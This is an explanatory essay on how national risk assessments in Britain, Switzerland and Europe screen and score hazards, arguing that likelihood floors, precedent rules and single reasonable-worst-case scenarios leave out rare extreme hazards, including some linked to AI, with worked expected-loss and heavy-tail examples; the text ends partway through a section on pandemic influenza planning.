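# National risk assessment, rare extreme hazards and AI

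## What a national risk assessment is and what it is for

In a national risk assessment, a government periodically identifies, scores and compares the serious risks facing the country. The result is a set of scenarios, such as a pandemic, a nationwide power cut or a large flood, each with a judgement of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Emergency planners, local authorities and the companies that run power and water networks use these scenarios to decide what to prepare for. Governments often keep part of the work secret and publish a version called the national risk register. Most entries are familiar kinds of emergency. It is harder to say whether the same method can handle hazards that are very unlikely and very destructive, a question that now extends to artificial intelligence (AI).

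The United Kingdom keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and a public National Risk Register. The government released the latest edition of the register, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The 2023 edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register* was the first based directly on the classified assessment, and officials withheld information from it only for specific reasons such as national security or commercial confidentiality. Some highly sensitive risks are still left out of the register, so a hazard missing from it may still be in the classified assessment.

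Switzerland runs a similar exercise, now in its fourth edition. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) summarises the results for 44 hazards. The Swiss drew on the British method, among others, but they also rank hazards by a measure that is not used in the British register.

### How common the practice is

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has done much of the comparative work. Its *National Risk Assessments* (2018) compared the assessments of twenty member countries. In 2014 the OECD adopted a recommendation on "critical risks", prompted by the 2011 earthquake in Japan, the volcanic ash cloud over Europe and a run of epidemics. The OECD asks governments to consider all kinds of hazard within one framework, and to judge each by both its likelihood and its potential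 to cause nationally significant consequences.

The OECD's *Tracking Progress in the Governance of Critical Risks* reports on a later survey of 34 countries. The number with a national risk assessment had risen significantly since 2016, and most had updated theirs at least once. Publishing a risk register, which was rare in 2016, had become common. Some of the growth came about because the European Union requires an assessment from countries that want its regional funds.

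Governments have found it harder to act on the results. The OECD's survey found that they still make too little use of their assessments when deciding what to invest in, a gap that the COVID-19 pandemic exposed most clearly in stockpiles and spare capacity. The survey also found that the most common tools for anticipating risks focus on the best-known ones, and that support for public research on specific emerging risks had fallen.

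Some countries have gone without a national assessment. Arnagretta Hunter and Rumtin Sepasspour, both of the Australian National University, wrote in The Canberra Times that Australia "has never conducted a national risk assessment". An earlier Labor government had run a security exercise that covered only malicious risks such as terrorism and espionage. An OECD overview by Jacobzone (2018), *Country Risk Assessment and Management*, listed Australia as having assessments at state level. Both accounts can be true, because states can assess their own risks while the federal government lacks a single agreed list, which is the gap Hunter and Sepasspour complain of. In November 2025, *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent*, a commentary in The Strategist on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, still called for a national standard for assessing catastrophic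 risk, although the country had by then assessed its climate risks.

### Who supplies the judgements and who uses them

In the UK, a unit at the centre of government runs the exercise, but departments do most of the assessing. Internal guidance from an earlier round, disclosed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), assigns each risk an owner, normally a department. The owner defines the scenario, consults scientific advisers, the intelligence community, industry and academics where appropriate, and enters estimates of likelihood and harm in a spreadsheet. The central unit converts the entries into scores and challenges those it doubts. Standing expert groups, on subjects from cyber attacks to behavioural science, independently review the risks that cut across most departments. For the 2026 register, the government also drew reviewers from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, partly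 to guard against groupthink.

The UK government assigns each risk in the classified assessment to a lead department, which plans for it. If that department is also the risk owner, it helps set the score of a risk it may later have to spend money on, which is a good reason to want the outside challenge to be strong.

A risk can also end up with no owner. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, helped an Eastern European country with its first whole-of-government assessment. According to the institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025), the assessment revealed risks that no department was managing, and political leaders then assigned them. The institute has an interest in showing that such assessments are worthwhile, but the finding is easy to believe, because each department can assume that a hazard on the border of its subject belongs to another.

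Switzerland gathers expert judgements for its national risk assessment in workshops. The Federal Office for Civil Protection involved 265 specialists in the 2025 round: 180 from public bodies, 68 from the private sector and 17 from academia. People who run railways and hospitals have a good idea of how a flood or a power cut would affect them. But with 17 academics for 44 hazards, few participants can judge a hazard that only researchers have studied closely.

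The British register is meant for professionals, including businesses and voluntary organisations; the government directs households to a separate website. England also has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, local authorities and health providers. Each forum writes a community risk register for its own area. The London register adapts the national risks to the capital, and the Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register* adapts the London register to a single borough.

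Two Swiss organisations show how people use the scenarios. The national railway company uses them to check its planning assumptions and design exercises. The country's disaster medicine network used selected scenarios to estimate casualty numbers and timeframes, then worked out the demands on healthcare from those estimates. Both needed a specific event with figures. A hospital would find it harder to plan from a probability distribution over every possible flood, even though the distribution contains more information.

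### From a list of hazards to a plan

The work follows much the same order in both countries. Officials list the hazards that might matter, then drop those below an inclusion threshold, which is the minimum likelihood, impact or evidence a hazard needs to enter the assessment. They write one scenario for each remaining hazard. In Britain this is the reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Assessors score the scenario's likelihood and then its impact. Officials plot the two scores on a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with one axis for each, and planners decide what to prepare.

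River flooding is a simple example. It easily passes the screen, since the Environment Agency estimates that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk from some kind of flooding. The British register separates river flooding from tidal and surface-water flooding. Its river scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, after which people lose essential services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Assessors judge how likely a flood on that scale is over the next five years and estimate the harm, including deaths, evacuations, economic cost and lost services. All three kinds of flooding fall in the same cell of the matrix. Planning then happens at several levels. The Cabinet Office's *Fluvial flooding*, an entry in an earlier edition, mentions fixed and temporary defences and public warnings, while local forums plan for their own rivers and low-lying land.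 The Swiss scenario is instead defined by the size of the flood, one that recurs about once in 300 years, in several streams and rivers.

Much of this preparation would also help in other emergencies. A hospital that loses power needs a generator whether the cause is a flood, a storm or a cyber attack. Planners use the term "common consequences" for effects that many risks share, and the Cabinet Office describes "generic capabilities" that the government develops to deal with them whatever the cause. The approach also gives some protection against events nobody foresaw, provided their effects resemble those of events on the list.

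The matrix helps to decide which risks get their own plan. Under the guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry disclosed, risks in the red part of the matrix probably need specific planning, while generic planning covers risks of limited or moderate impact. For significant but less likely risks, which include rare and severe hazards, the guidance leaves the choice between specific and generic planning to judgement, based on the evidence.

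There are signs that generic planning is weaker in practice than on paper. The OECD found that most countries following its recommendation had adopted an all-hazards strategy, but most had not set out and developed the core capabilities that major disasters commonly require. Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found in *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) that the centre of government did not fully know whether the various sectors would rely on specific or generic plans for severe space weather, meaning solar storms that can disrupt power and satellites.

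### Kinds of risk and expected loss

Risk assessors distinguish a hazard, a non-malicious source of harm such as a flood, from a threat, a malicious one such as an attack. "Hazard" can cover both where the difference does not matter. The difference matters for estimating likelihood, because attackers change their plans. Britain therefore assesses threats over a shorter period than non-malicious hazards. Swiss experts judge how plausible an attack is instead of how likely it is.

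An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, while a chronic risk is a long-running problem that gradually causes damage, such as antibiotic resistance. The older British guidance included chronic risks in the main assessment and asked their owners to describe an increase or decrease over a set period. The UK government now assesses chronic risks separately, using a different method, and includes AI's evolving impact among them. Risk owners must still give evidence of how chronic risks worsen acute ones.

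Researchers who study much larger disasters use two further terms. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or permanent collapse. A national assessment can include such events, but it covers their effects on one country. Under the British guidance, for instance, the fatality score includes deaths in the UK and of British nationals abroad. If a worldwide famine killed a hundred million people, few of them British, most of those deaths would not add to the score, although the famine could still score highly for its effects on trade or food supply.

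Expected loss is probability multiplied by consequence. Suppose that a storm has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any year and would kill 50 people. Its expected loss is 5 deaths a year. An event with a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing 500,000 people has the same expected loss, though no emergency planner would treat the two alike. When a hazard can occur in several sizes, its total expected loss is the sum over all of them:

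expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + …

where each p is the annual probability of one version of the event and each L is the loss it would cause.

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection converts harm into Swiss francs and ranks hazards by expected loss per year. Pandemics and electricity shortages rank far above all other hazards. Earthquakes, which could do great damage but happen less often, come third, and inland flooding comes fifth. But each figure is based on a single scenario of "major" intensity, so the ranking leaves out larger and smaller versions of the same hazard. For earthquakes, the scenario is a magnitude 6.5 event in an area dense with infrastructure.

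### Preparing for emergencies and ranking dangers

A government may want a national risk assessment to prepare for emergencies or to learn which dangers are greatest in total. The two aims call for different rules, and those rules differ most for rare, extreme hazards.

The British guidance describes the assessment as "pragmatically selective", a tool for strategic planning that is not meant to cover every risk. Officials may leave out a risk because its impact resembles that of a more likely one. This is sensible for planning, because if two hazards would each black out the country for a week, one plan can serve for both. But leaving out the less likely hazard would be a mistake in a ranking of total danger, because that hazard still adds its own expected deaths to the total.

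Leaving out extreme scenarios has a similar effect. Suppose a moderate epidemic has an annual probability of 1 in 50 and would kill 50,000 people, while an extreme one has an annual probability of 1 in 5,000 and would kill 10 million. The moderate epidemic contributes 1,000 expected deaths a year and the extreme one 2,000. A health ministry could reasonably build its hospital plans around the moderate epidemic, but anyone who ranked epidemics by that scenario alone would miss two thirds of the expected deaths.

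Planners can fairly reply that nobody can measure a probability of 1 in 5,000 for an event without precedent. If the true figure were 1 in 50,000, the extreme version would contribute only 200 deaths a year, so a ranking by expected loss can depend on the number that experts know least about. Planners can add that budgets are limited and that preparing for the moderate epidemic also helps somewhat in the extreme one. The strength of their reply depends on how much it helps. Extra hospital beds and protective equipment can be useful at almost any scale, but an epidemic that disables the hospitals, the power supply and the government together may need different preparations. The disclosed guidance is little help in judging this, because it covers single events and does not score scenarios in which many different risks occur at once.

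The planners' reply would be more convincing if everyone treated the assessment only as a planning document. The same guidance describes it as a tool for both planning and prioritisation, and the UK government presents a list from the 2026 register as the country's most significant risks, based on likelihood and impact. Ministers, journalists and companies can easily read such a list as a ranking of dangers. If a rare hazard is missing, readers cannot tell from the register whether officials thought it negligible or decided that the entry for a more likely hazard already covered its effects.

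## How hazards are listed and screened out

A national risk assessment starts with far more hazards than anyone could score. In Britain, officials take candidates from government departments' own risk registers and keep those that look significant enough for the national assessment. The Swiss start with a catalogue of every hazard that could affect civil protection, then choose which to analyse. A hazard left out at this stage gets no score, however careful the later steps are.

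### Why the list has to be short

A single hazard can strike at many intensities, the same intensity can do very different amounts of damage, and one hazard can set off another. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010) give the example of Hurricane Katrina, where the harm depended heavily on whether certain dykes would hold, which nobody knew beforehand. The Commission concluded that a national assessment could not work out the probability of every possible outcome, and suggested that a first exercise could cover 50 to 100 scenarios.

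National lists are near that range. Switzerland analyses 44 hazards, and Britain's 2023 register had 89 risks. Montenegro considers 51 single-risk scenarios and 8 that combine several risks, according to the European Commission's *Second update on Preventing and managing disaster risk in Europe* (2025). Each entry takes a lot of work. The assessment behind Britain's 2023 register involved 25,000 pieces of data, or about 280 for each published risk, according to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*.

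A scenario also needs the right amount of detail. In guidance from about 2016, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials warned that "terrorism" is too broad a category to assess usefully, and that an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site is too narrow to help with general planning. They preferred a single entry for an explosive attack on a crowded place to separate entries for a shopping centre and a street. Their example of a well-described outcome was "Flooding of up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days." An emergency planner can work out how many boats and beds that would take, but a warning that a new technology might cause a global disaster gives no area, duration or number of casualties to plan for.

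### The British tests

The later guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry disclosed required a risk either to count as an emergency under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 or otherwise to pose a serious threat to national security. The Act covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, as well as war and terrorism that threaten serious damage to the country's security. Any national catastrophe would meet this requirement.

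There must also be a credible possibility that the risk will occur within two years. For a non-malicious hazard, this generally means evidence that its probability in the next year is at least 1 in 100,000. For an attack, officials need credible evidence that potential perpetrators have the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable, but there is no minimum probability. In the 2016 round, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre coordinated the evidence on intent and capability, except for cyber attacks, which a separate centre covered. The agency for protecting national infrastructure usually handled vulnerability.

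The rule for attacks can include a very unlikely attack, as long as somebody wants to carry it out and can. It excludes an attack that nobody can carry out now, even if the means are likely to be widely available in ten years.

Extreme hazards easily pass the impact test, which requires considerable harm and a major challenge for responders. Officials score harm in seven dimensions, such as human welfare, the economy and essential services, and a risk that scores zero in several of them is unlikely to be included.

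The rule that one scenario may represent others like it makes it harder for rare hazards to be listed. When a department proposes a new risk, a cross-government steering group considers whether its consequences are unique, and whether it is significantly more likely than existing entries with similar consequences. The group also considers where the risk would fall on the matrix and how that would affect planning. A rare hazard will probably not be more likely than an existing entry, so it needs unusual consequences to justify its own entry.

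It is unclear how unusual a hazard's consequences must be for it to get its own entry. Both a severe pandemic and a disaster that killed 20 million people in Britain would cause mass deaths, overwhelmed hospitals and failing services. The pandemic scenario in the 2010 security assessment involved 750,000 deaths, according to the *Supplementary Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), which he gave to the Inquiry as head of the government's crisis unit. An official who compared only the kinds of harm could decide that the pandemic entry already covered the larger disaster, even though a plan for 750,000 deaths would be of little use if 20 million people died.

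### When the rules were written

The disclosed guidance has no date, but it almost certainly belongs to the 2019 round. According to Hargreaves, officials that year merged the assessment of domestic emergencies with the one for national security, and began to look only two years ahead. The guidance uses the same two-year window and describes a new method for the merged assessment. Its exhibit number also comes just before that of the 2019 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published in part.

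The likelihood floor predates 2019. Both the 2012 security assessment and the 2016 guidance on domestic emergencies required a risk to have at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring over five years, which is 1 in 100,000 a year if spread evenly. So officials expressed the floor differently in 2019 but left it at about the same level.

It is not known whether the floor still applies. After the 2019 round, officials commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering (2023) to review the method. The next full assessment, finished in 2022, had longer time windows for some risks and a narrower scope. It also had its own methodology annex, which is in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence as *2022 NSRA*. The UK government has since said it "reviewed and strengthened" the assessment in response to the Inquiry. The introduction to the 2023 register mentions a threshold for inclusion but gives no figure.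 The floor lasted from 2012 to 2019 and may well have lasted longer, but it would be wrong to quote it as current policy.

The 2019 guidance also gives 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001% in one place, which looks like a misprint. The correct percentage is 0.001%, and 0.00001% would be 1 in 10 million. Somebody probably wrote the probability as a decimal, 0.00001, and added a percent sign. The intended figure is almost certainly 1 in 100,000, because it appears twice in the guidance and matches the earlier rounds.

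### What a likelihood floor leaves out

The UK has about 69 million residents. Suppose that an event would kill all of them and that its annual probability is exactly at the floor. Its expected toll is

69,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 690 deaths a year.

An event with a 1 in 100 annual chance would have to kill 69,000 people to have the same expected toll of 690 deaths a year, and a national assessment would almost certainly include it. If the deadlier event were slightly less likely, at 1 in 110,000 a year, it would still cause about 627 expected deaths a year, but officials could drop it as too unlikely. An accident with a 1 in 50 annual chance of killing 100 people would easily pass the likelihood test, although its expected toll is only 2 deaths a year.

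This happens because officials apply the same minimum likelihood to every hazard, whatever its impact. If they set a minimum for expected loss instead, hazards with a greater impact would qualify at a lower likelihood. With a minimum of 10 expected deaths a year, a hazard that would kill 1,000 people would need an annual probability of at least 1 in 100, while one that would kill all 69 million residents would need only 1 in 6.9 million.

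Uncertainty about small probabilities makes a strict floor hard to defend. Planners say that nobody can measure the probabilities of extreme scenarios, and they are partly right. In 2012 the security assessors stopped marking the exact position of risks within the squares of their matrix because they thought it misleading, and settled for telling orders of magnitude apart. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, a hazard that experts put at 1 in 300,000 might really have a probability of 1 in 30,000, and officials would have excluded it by mistake. Overlooking a real catastrophe could do far more harm than spending some staff time scoring an unnecessary scenario.

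The result also depends on how officials divide up a hazard, because they test the likelihood of a specific scenario. Suppose the same national catastrophe could come about in ten separate ways, each with an annual probability of 1 in 200,000. Each one fails the test, but together they have an annual probability of about 1 in 20,000, five times the floor. The guidance encourages generic scenarios, and officials could combine the ten into one. But if the ten causes belong to different departments, it may be nobody's job to combine them.

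The time window matters most for hazards that are growing. A hazard with an annual probability of 1 in 1 million that doubled every year would pass the floor in four years. Assessors looking two years ahead would miss it, while those looking five years ahead could catch it. The 2010 security assessment considered risks over both 5 and 20 years, and the 2015 version put more weight on the 20-year view. The merged 2019 assessment shortened the window to two years. Since the 2022 round, the UK has assessed non-malicious risks over five years but malicious ones still over two. This makes it easier to miss an attack that will become possible in four years than an accident that will become possible at the same time.

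### Risks set aside for lack of evidence

Officials place a risk that fails the tests "under review", which means that they may consider it again later. They added this list to the security assessment in 2012 for risks that had narrowly missed the threshold. In the 2019 guidance, there are five possible reasons for putting a risk there:

- Its impact would not be enough to challenge central government.
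- Its reasonable worst-case scenario is too unlikely, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 for the coming year or two.
- Its impact is similar to that of another, more likely risk.
- Its description is so specific that officials cannot complete parts of the assessment.
- There is not enough evidence to assess it.

Rare extreme hazards can be left out of a national risk assessment because they are unlikely or because they resemble another risk. Leaving a hazard out for lack of evidence is more worrying, because officials can do this without having judged the risk to be small, and they may have no idea how likely it is.

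The evidence that the likelihood test requires is also hard to produce. By a statistical rule of thumb, if a hazard has not occurred in *n* years and conditions have stayed the same, we can be 95% confident that its annual probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing this way that a hazard is below the British floor would require a record of about 300,000 years without an occurrence.

The European Commission's *Reporting Guidelines on Disaster Risk Management* (2019) suggest using geological data to extend the record for volcanoes, earthquakes and tsunamis, while a ten-year-old technology has at most ten years of history. If it has caused no disaster in that time, the history alone is compatible with any annual probability from practically zero to about 1 in 4.

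Evidence about such a technology has to come from other sources, such as experiments, near misses or the judgement of specialists. The British guidance lets departments propose a new risk on the basis of new research, lessons from emergencies and exercises in any country, or a change in circumstances, such as an attacker's growing capability. But the screening rules do not specify how strong the evidence must be when there are no past events to count, so a cautious official could reasonably conclude that there is never enough.

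Keeping a hazard under review is better than forgetting it, but does not lead directly to any preparation. Risk owners begin the quantitative assessment only after officials have agreed which risks to include. The government then uses the most significant assessed risks to decide which common consequences to plan for, so a hazard under review does not affect that decision. Unless somebody funds research on the hazard, the evidence may be just as thin when the next round begins.

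The European Commission, by contrast, accepts that the precautionary principle can justify including a risk whose likelihood nobody can accurately assess, if its consequences are likely to be substantial and irreversible. Countries that include such a risk should also try to improve the evidence. This seems a better rule for extreme hazards, because ministers remain aware of the hazard while researchers study it. But the rule only permits inclusion, so countries can still use the British approach.

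### The Swiss rule of precedent

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection selects a hazard only if it is possible in the country and has already done serious harm there or abroad. The rule sets no minimum probability, so the list can include rare events that have harmed other countries. The Swiss list includes a solar storm, a volcanic eruption abroad that disrupts air traffic, and a meteorite that explodes over a populated area. In the meteorite scenario, the shock wave affects an area of 150 by 200 kilometres. A meteor did explode near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, injuring more than a thousand people.

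A rule that requires a precedent excludes any hazard that has never caused serious damage anywhere, however good the reasons for worrying about it. An assessor who followed this rule in 1944 would have left out nuclear weapons. The rule also always excludes human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it as a precedent.

How much the rule excludes depends on how broadly assessors define a hazard. The Swiss analyse the release of smallpox at a trade fair, although no terrorist is known to have released smallpox. Presumably the scenario qualifies because there have been other biological attacks. By the same reasoning, an engineered disease worse than any in history could count as a pandemic. So the Swiss could include more unprecedented events by treating them as severe versions of familiar ones.

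The Swiss test for including attacks is also looser than the British test was in 2019. One Swiss scenario is a series of cyberattacks on government and business over several months. The experts found no concrete sign of a likely perpetrator and thought the campaign would be very difficult to carry out, but they rated it "somewhat plausible" and kept it in the analysis. Under the British test, the lack of anyone with both the intent and the capability would have been a reason to leave it out.

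A list based on precedent tends to follow recent events. In the 2025 edition, the Swiss added rockfall, heavy rain with surface runoff, and gas shortages. The foreword to the public summary mentions the rockfall at the Swiss village of Blatten among the disasters that had made headlines. They also dropped severe weather, data centre outages, and attacks on hazardous materials carried by rail. The Swiss attribute the changes to new findings and events, existing protective measures, and developments in technology.

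### The European 0.6% threshold

The European Union (EU) has a rule under which a severe enough impact can make up for low likelihood. Each country decides what counts as a key risk, and may leave out a severe one if it is very unlikely. The EU's 2019 reporting guidelines are not binding, and their risk-assessment part has no threshold above which a risk must be included. The rule is sometimes wrongly described as a requirement in those guidelines to include any risk that would cost more than 0.6% of gross national income, however rare it is.

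The threshold comes from the European Commission's 2010 guidelines, which proposed that countries consider at least all significant hazards that occur on average once or more in 100 years and have large enough potential impacts. The Commission set the levels at more than 50 people affected, economic and environmental costs above €100 million, and a political or social impact that is at least significant. When the likely impacts exceed 0.6% of gross national income, countries should also consider less likely hazards, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis. The wording "should be considered" is much weaker than a legal duty.

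For a country with a national income of €500 billion, the threshold is €3 billion. This means the country can leave out a hazard with a higher expected loss than one that qualifies. A hazard with a 1 in 100 annual chance of causing just over €100 million in damage meets the economic test, with an expected loss of about €1 million a year. A hazard with a 1 in 200 annual chance of causing €2 billion in damage has an expected loss of €10 million a year, but the country need not consider it because it is too rare for the ordinary rule and its damage is below the threshold for the exception.

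The 2010 rule still makes it much easier for extreme hazards to qualify than the British floor does. An event that killed every resident would qualify whether its annual probability was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. But with no lower limit on probability, the rule would admit any catastrophe somebody can imagine, and a country with room for 50 to 100 scenarios would need another way to choose among them, which the Commission did not provide. Its 2010 guidelines also left out armed conflict, terrorism and other malicious threats, including any deliberately caused catastrophe.

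Officials can keep the list short without choosing every entry by likelihood. A government with 80 places on its list could reserve three or four for the most severe hazards that fail the likelihood test. It would have to drop a few less important ordinary scenarios and accept that some of the reserved places would go to hazards that turn out to be negligible. That seems a reasonable trade-off, although officials would still have to write scenarios specific enough to plan for.

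### How the split between acute and chronic risks removes hazards

Some hazards are removed from the main register because they develop slowly. Britain used to assess chronic risks alongside acute ones, which was awkward. The examples in the 2019 guidance include modern slavery and child sexual abuse, which occur every day, so there is no point in estimating the probability that they will occur. Risk owners instead had to describe a change over a set period. If a crime had 10,000 victims, for instance, the scenario might be a rise to 15,000 within two years. Assessors could then judge how likely that rise was and how much harm it would do.

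This gave assessors something to score, but the score depended heavily on the size of increase and length of period the owner chose. A crime that harmed the same large number of people every year would be difficult to describe at all. The security assessors had met a similar problem in 2012 with what they called persistent trend risks, which involve many events and perpetrators. They could learn little about whether a trend would get worse by judging the intent and capability of particular attackers, so they considered the wider pressures behind the trend and the country's resilience to them.

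In the 2022 round, the government took chronic risks out of the main assessment and promised a separate process for them. The Cabinet Office said this would make the register easier to use for people who prepare for emergencies. That is a fair reason, since an ambulance service can rehearse for a train crash but can do little about a decades-long trend.

Assessing chronic and acute risks separately can miss a sudden disaster that has a slow cause. For example, antibiotics could gradually stop working before an epidemic of a bacterial disease breaks out. If the acute assessors assume that today's antibiotics still work, and the chronic assessors describe only the gradual loss, neither assessment will include the worst outcome. Risk owners must currently show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which should help if they look far enough ahead. The same problem arises for AI, whose evolving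 impact the government classes as chronic.

In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the longer window for non-malicious hazards but asked the government to include extreme risks in its chronic assessment and to look 15 to 25 years ahead. Forecasting that far ahead is hard, but if a hazard takes 20 years to develop, assessors who look only five years ahead will mostly see its early stages, when it still appears manageable.

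### What European countries reported

Every three years, countries in the EU's civil protection scheme, some of which are outside the EU, must send the European Commission a summary of their risk assessments. A 2025 review by Commission staff found that 32 of the 37 countries reported in the 2023 cycle. Iceland, North Macedonia, Moldova, Türkiye and Ukraine did not. The summaries include a category for high-impact, low-probability risks, and 28 countries named at least one, down from 29 in the 2020 cycle. Countries most often named nuclear and radiological accidents and earthquakes, and there was little agreement on other risks.

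Each country decides for itself what "low probability" means, so the reports don't show that most of Europe already assesses extreme hazards. Under the 2010 guidelines, the ordinary list covered events expected at least once a century, so a country could reasonably apply the label to an earthquake expected once in 500 years. Such an earthquake is 200 times more likely than an event at the British floor. The two most common choices also have many precedents. The reports are therefore compatible with the finding of the New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson that national risk assessments tend to omit global catastrophes.

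Countries also remove risks from the rare and severe category, and fewer of them put nuclear accidents, industrial accidents and floods there than in 2020. According to the Commission's staff, the main reasons are that a country now thinks the risk is more likely or expects it to do less damage, perhaps because of better protection. These are good reasons to move a risk to another category. But the 2019 guidelines also allow a country to decide that an event is too unlikely to be a key risk, and the category totals do not show how often that happened.

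More than half of the countries named emerging risks, although fewer did so than in 2020. The most common were drought, extreme weather and political or geopolitical risks, followed by others such as infrastructure failures, floods and cyber risks. The Commission's staff found that no new risk category had emerged.

That finding partly reflects how the staff sorted the reports. Their categories are broad, and an unfamiliar hazard could go unnoticed in one of them. "Political and geopolitical risks", for example, covers everything from armed conflict to disinformation. The reports were also uneven. Nearly a third of the reporting countries did not provide adequate summaries. Six made only minor changes and did not update their assessments, and Malta only confirmed its findings from 2015.

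Over a third of the countries mention foresight, meaning organised attempts to anticipate future risks, and Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands scan for new developments as part of their assessments. But the Commission's staff found that this work often focuses on the short term and rarely on the long term. It is probably better at detecting a worsening drought than a hazard that has not yet done any damage.

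## How one scenario comes to stand for a whole hazard

Once a hazard is on the list, someone has to decide which version of it to score. An epidemic could kill ten people or ten million. In Britain, the department responsible for the risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. The likelihood and impact scores, and often the size of the stockpile, then depend on that scenario.

### Writing the scenario

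Under 2019 guidance disclosed by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible", and the department needed evidence for it, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Officials asked for the same kind of scenario for every risk so that they would not compare the best case of one with the worst case of another. Otherwise, a transport department might describe an ordinary train crash while a health department described the worst epidemic it could think of.

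The UK government says that leaving out highly unlikely extremes keeps preparations proportionate, but its definition does not give a probability below which a version of a hazard is too unlikely to use. One department could stop at an event expected once in 100 years and another at one expected once in 1,000, and both would have followed the rule. Their scenarios would not be comparable, although the rule was meant to make them so.

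The need for evidence can keep unprecedented hazards off the list. It also biases the scenarios towards past events and makes it hard to write one for something like an AI system outside human control.

### The Swiss rule of one intensity

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National risk analysis report* (2020) describes "significant", "major" and "extreme" versions of each hazard. A significant event is considerably worse than an everyday one. A major event is of great intensity, although much worse is conceivable in Switzerland. An extreme event is "barely conceivable" there. Experts estimate damage and frequency for the major version only, and the report describes the other two only briefly.

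The descriptions at least let readers see what the Swiss have left out. The major earthquake has a magnitude of about 6.5, causes damage within 80 kilometres and strikes on a weekday morning in late spring. The extreme one has a magnitude of about 7.0, causes damage within 120 kilometres (more than twice the area) and strikes on a winter night.

For dams, the two versions differ in kind as well as size. In the major accident, a rockslide pushes water over the dam after a few days' warning, and a few thousand people are at risk. In the extreme accident, the dam fails without warning and almost the whole reservoir empties into a densely populated valley within minutes. An evacuation plan that relies on a few days' warning would be useless in the extreme accident.

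The Swiss rule also doesn't guarantee that the scenarios are equally rare, because officials choose a "major" version by describing its intensity, and experts estimate its frequency afterwards. A major heatwave might be among the worst tenth of heatwaves, while a major dam accident might be among the worst hundredth of dam accidents. The Swiss would then leave out much more of the danger for one hazard than for the other.

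### How much danger lies beyond the scenario

The amount of danger that a single scenario leaves out depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For losses that vary enormously in size, statisticians often use a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an event causes a loss greater than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest loss that counts as an event and a is the tail exponent. If a is 3, doubling the size of the loss makes events 8 times rarer. If a is 1.2, doubling it makes them only about 2.3 times rarer. A distribution with a low exponent is called heavy-tailed, because very large events remain fairly common.

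To find how much of the expected loss comes from the worst fraction f of events, we first need the loss that only this fraction exceeds. Setting the probability above equal to f gives a threshold of m × f^(−1/a). Adding up the expected loss from all events above the threshold, and dividing by the expected loss from all events, gives

share of expected loss = f^(1 − 1/a)

for any a greater than 1. (If a is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite.) The table shows the share for several values.

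| Tail exponent a | Worst 10% of events | Worst 1% | Worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 68% | 46% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 5% | 1% |

If assessors ignore the worst 1% of events, they leave out about 5% of the expected loss when a is 3, but nearly half of it when a is 1.2. The share is larger for heavy-tailed hazards because the greater damage from their larger events nearly offsets the rarity of those events. If events are grouped into size ranges, each running from one size to double that size, each range contributes 13% less expected loss than the range below it when a is 1.2, and 75% less when a is 3.

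The tail exponent also determines how well a scenario at the cut-off represents the events beyond it. Suppose the smallest event kills 100 people. If a is 3, one event in a hundred kills more than about 460 people, and those events kill about 700 on average. A plan for 460 deaths would still be some use in those events. If a is 1.2, one event in a hundred kills more than about 4,600 people, and those events kill about 28,000 on average, six times as many as a plan based on the cut-off would allow for.

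Real hazards fit this model only roughly. Deaths cannot exceed the population, and a limit of 69 million, roughly the UK's population, would lower the worst 1%'s share of expected deaths in the last example from 46% to about 43%. A bigger problem is that nobody can estimate the exponent precisely from a few large events, and the table shows that the worst 1%'s share is very different for exponents of 1.2 and 2.

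We can still guess which hazards have heavier tails. A train crash can kill few people who aren't on the trains or near the track. An epidemic can keep growing because each infected person can infect others, so its final size depends heavily on whether somebody stops it early. Leaving out the extremes therefore probably matters much more for epidemics.

### The pandemic that fitted neither scenario

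From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, his officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. They estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case.

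In the 2016 version of the scenario, described in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Pandemic Influenza* (2023), up to half the population falls ill and up to 20% of staff are absent for two or three weeks at the peak. The health department also wrote a much smaller scenario for an emerging infectious disease other than influenza.

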